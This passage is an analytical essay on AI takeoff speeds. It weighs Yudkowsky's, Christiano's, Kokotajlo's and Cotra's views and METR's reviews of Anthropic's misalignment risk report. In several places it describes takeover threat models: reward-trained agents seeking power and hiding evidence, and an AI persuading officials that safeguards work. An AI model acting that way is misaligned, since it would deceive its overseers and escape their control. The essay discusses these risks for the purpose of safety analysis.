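In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, explain the reasons for this pessimism. They expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, and point out that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. But their case rests mainly on the claims that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. These claims could be true whether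 AI takes eight months or eight years to go from human-level to superhuman, unless researchers use the time to find better methods.

The value of extra time therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If a longer takeoff doubled the chance of solving it, the gain would be 40 percentage points if the chance started at 40%, but only one point if it started at 1%. Neither definition of takeoff helps to determine which case is closer to the truth.

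Extra time might matter even on Yudkowsky's view, if governments used it. Bensinger and colleagues believe that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe, and they say AI's fast pace has caught governments and voters unprepared. Yudkowsky can hold that a four-year doubling would make no difference only if he also expects governments not to act on the warning, and his view of the pandemic response suggests that he expects this.

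A slower takeoff could make alignment harder. One reader of *Takeoff Speeds* reasoned that in a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI only has to prevent the creation of misaligned ones. In a slow takeoff, several superintelligences may already be competing, some of them misaligned. An aligned AI would then have to compete with them while staying safe, and staying safe would probably make it somewhat less capable.

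Christiano agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. He doubted that either kind of plan would do well in a messy real world, and had more hope for plans that work across several simple scenarios. Knowing the speed of takeoff is less important for choosing such a plan.

By 2026, Christiano had become much more alarmed about the near future, though Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff. In September, he roughly estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November, according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened a lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He called the chance "something like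 a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%. This isn't necessarily an increase since September, because 4% is also closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%.

Part of the warning concerns how fast AI capability could grow. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers might see more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Counting that period as nine years, progress would be at least 18 times as fast as it has been recently. He believes this would lead to superintelligence, make alignment technically harder and quickly raise the stakes of failure.

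Another part of alignment risk doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and Christiano fears this could motivate the agents to seek power and hide the evidence. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

The warning is also partly about timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is close to one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. A risk estimate for a fixed period doesn't separate the chance that superintelligence arrives from the chance that it then takes over. A 10% risk over one year could mean that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving and would certainly take over, or that it is certain to arrive and has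 a 10% chance of taking over. Christiano's view lies in between, since he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

The slow takeoff Christiano predicted in 2018 would be hard to fit into his three-year window. If world output grows by 3% in 2026, it will have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three years to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. The doubling could still come first if AI takes over later or not at all. But anyone who shares his present worries can't count on several years of explosive growth as a warning.

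METR's reviews of Anthropic concern the risk from existing systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that methods like the report's would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

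A judgement that risk is low because AI has limited capability will stop being valid as capability grows. If AI has to become eight times as capable before it could defeat its safeguards, developers have three years when capability doubles annually and three months when it doubles monthly. Jurkovic and colleagues did not estimate how fast capability will grow. Their finding gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it implies that one would have worse consequences, because limited capability was the main reason the risk was low.

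Outsiders cannot easily judge how soon the finding will go out of date. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Unlike world output, which the public can look up, the figures that would show a capability takeoff under way are largely private.

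### Measures aimed at the risk

Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions that would make it safer. He listed five, and judged each over the "crucial period" leading up to the first major potential point of no return:

- Smaller alignment failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one (warning shots).
- The important AI systems differ from one another, and are not all versions of the same model.
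- Many more people are much more worried about AI risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects, with no small group far ahead.
- The world is visibly in upheaval, with new technology changing the strategic situation.

The more of these conditions hold, and the more strongly, the slower the takeoff. Kokotajlo accepted that this definition is imprecise, but preferred it to a precise one that doesn't capture what matters. Others suggested adding how far the parties cooperate and how well they foresee events, and he agreed that his list was incomplete.

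By his standard, the period up to late 2026 looks fairly slow, although world output has barely changed. Newspapers have reported alarming incidents, several companies are close competitors, and many insiders are worried. There has been less visible upheaval, at least in the economy. But the conditions apply to the period before a point of no return, and nobody can be sure when that point will come or whether it has already passed. His definition may therefore be even harder to apply in time than Christiano's.

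Defining "slow" to mean that people had warnings and took them seriously also makes it harder to ask whether slow takeoffs are safer, because the answer is then almost yes by definition. Other conditions, such as variety among AI systems, may not help. Suppose each of ten systems has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 5% chance that all ten are dangerous. If their flaws are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. Variety is safer if the other systems can contain the dangerous ones, but more dangerous if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

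Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure that lies between capability and output. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved physical technology over about the past 20 years, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI can do all their scientists' intellectual work.

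In the classic fast takeoff, she writes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then takes months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. In her slow version, AI must automate the physical production of chips and machines as well as research before progress really speeds up. The physical effects begin earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who worry less about AI expect scientific research to speed up only modestly, which she calls no takeoff.

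Cotra's measure is directly relevant to several kinds of risk. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be 200 years ahead in weapons technology. At two years per calendar year, the same lead would put it one year ahead. Cotra also uses the measure to argue for slowing down, if that would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. In a note on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that physical technology is a better guide than AI's cognitive abilities to how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies.

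Fields will not all advance at the same pace, so the size of a lead depends on how progress is averaged across them. If in one year AI achieves 100 years of progress in chip design, ten in batteries and one in spacecraft, the mean is 37 years and the median is ten. A six-month lead then amounts to about 18 years of progress by the mean or five by the median.

A more serious objection is that AI might become dangerous without new physical technology. It wouldn't need any to recruit allies, confuse the public or persuade officials that the safeguards work. Cotra notes that in the fast scenario, physical technology doesn't improve much while AI is improving itself, so her measure would still look almost normal during the months in which people might lose control.
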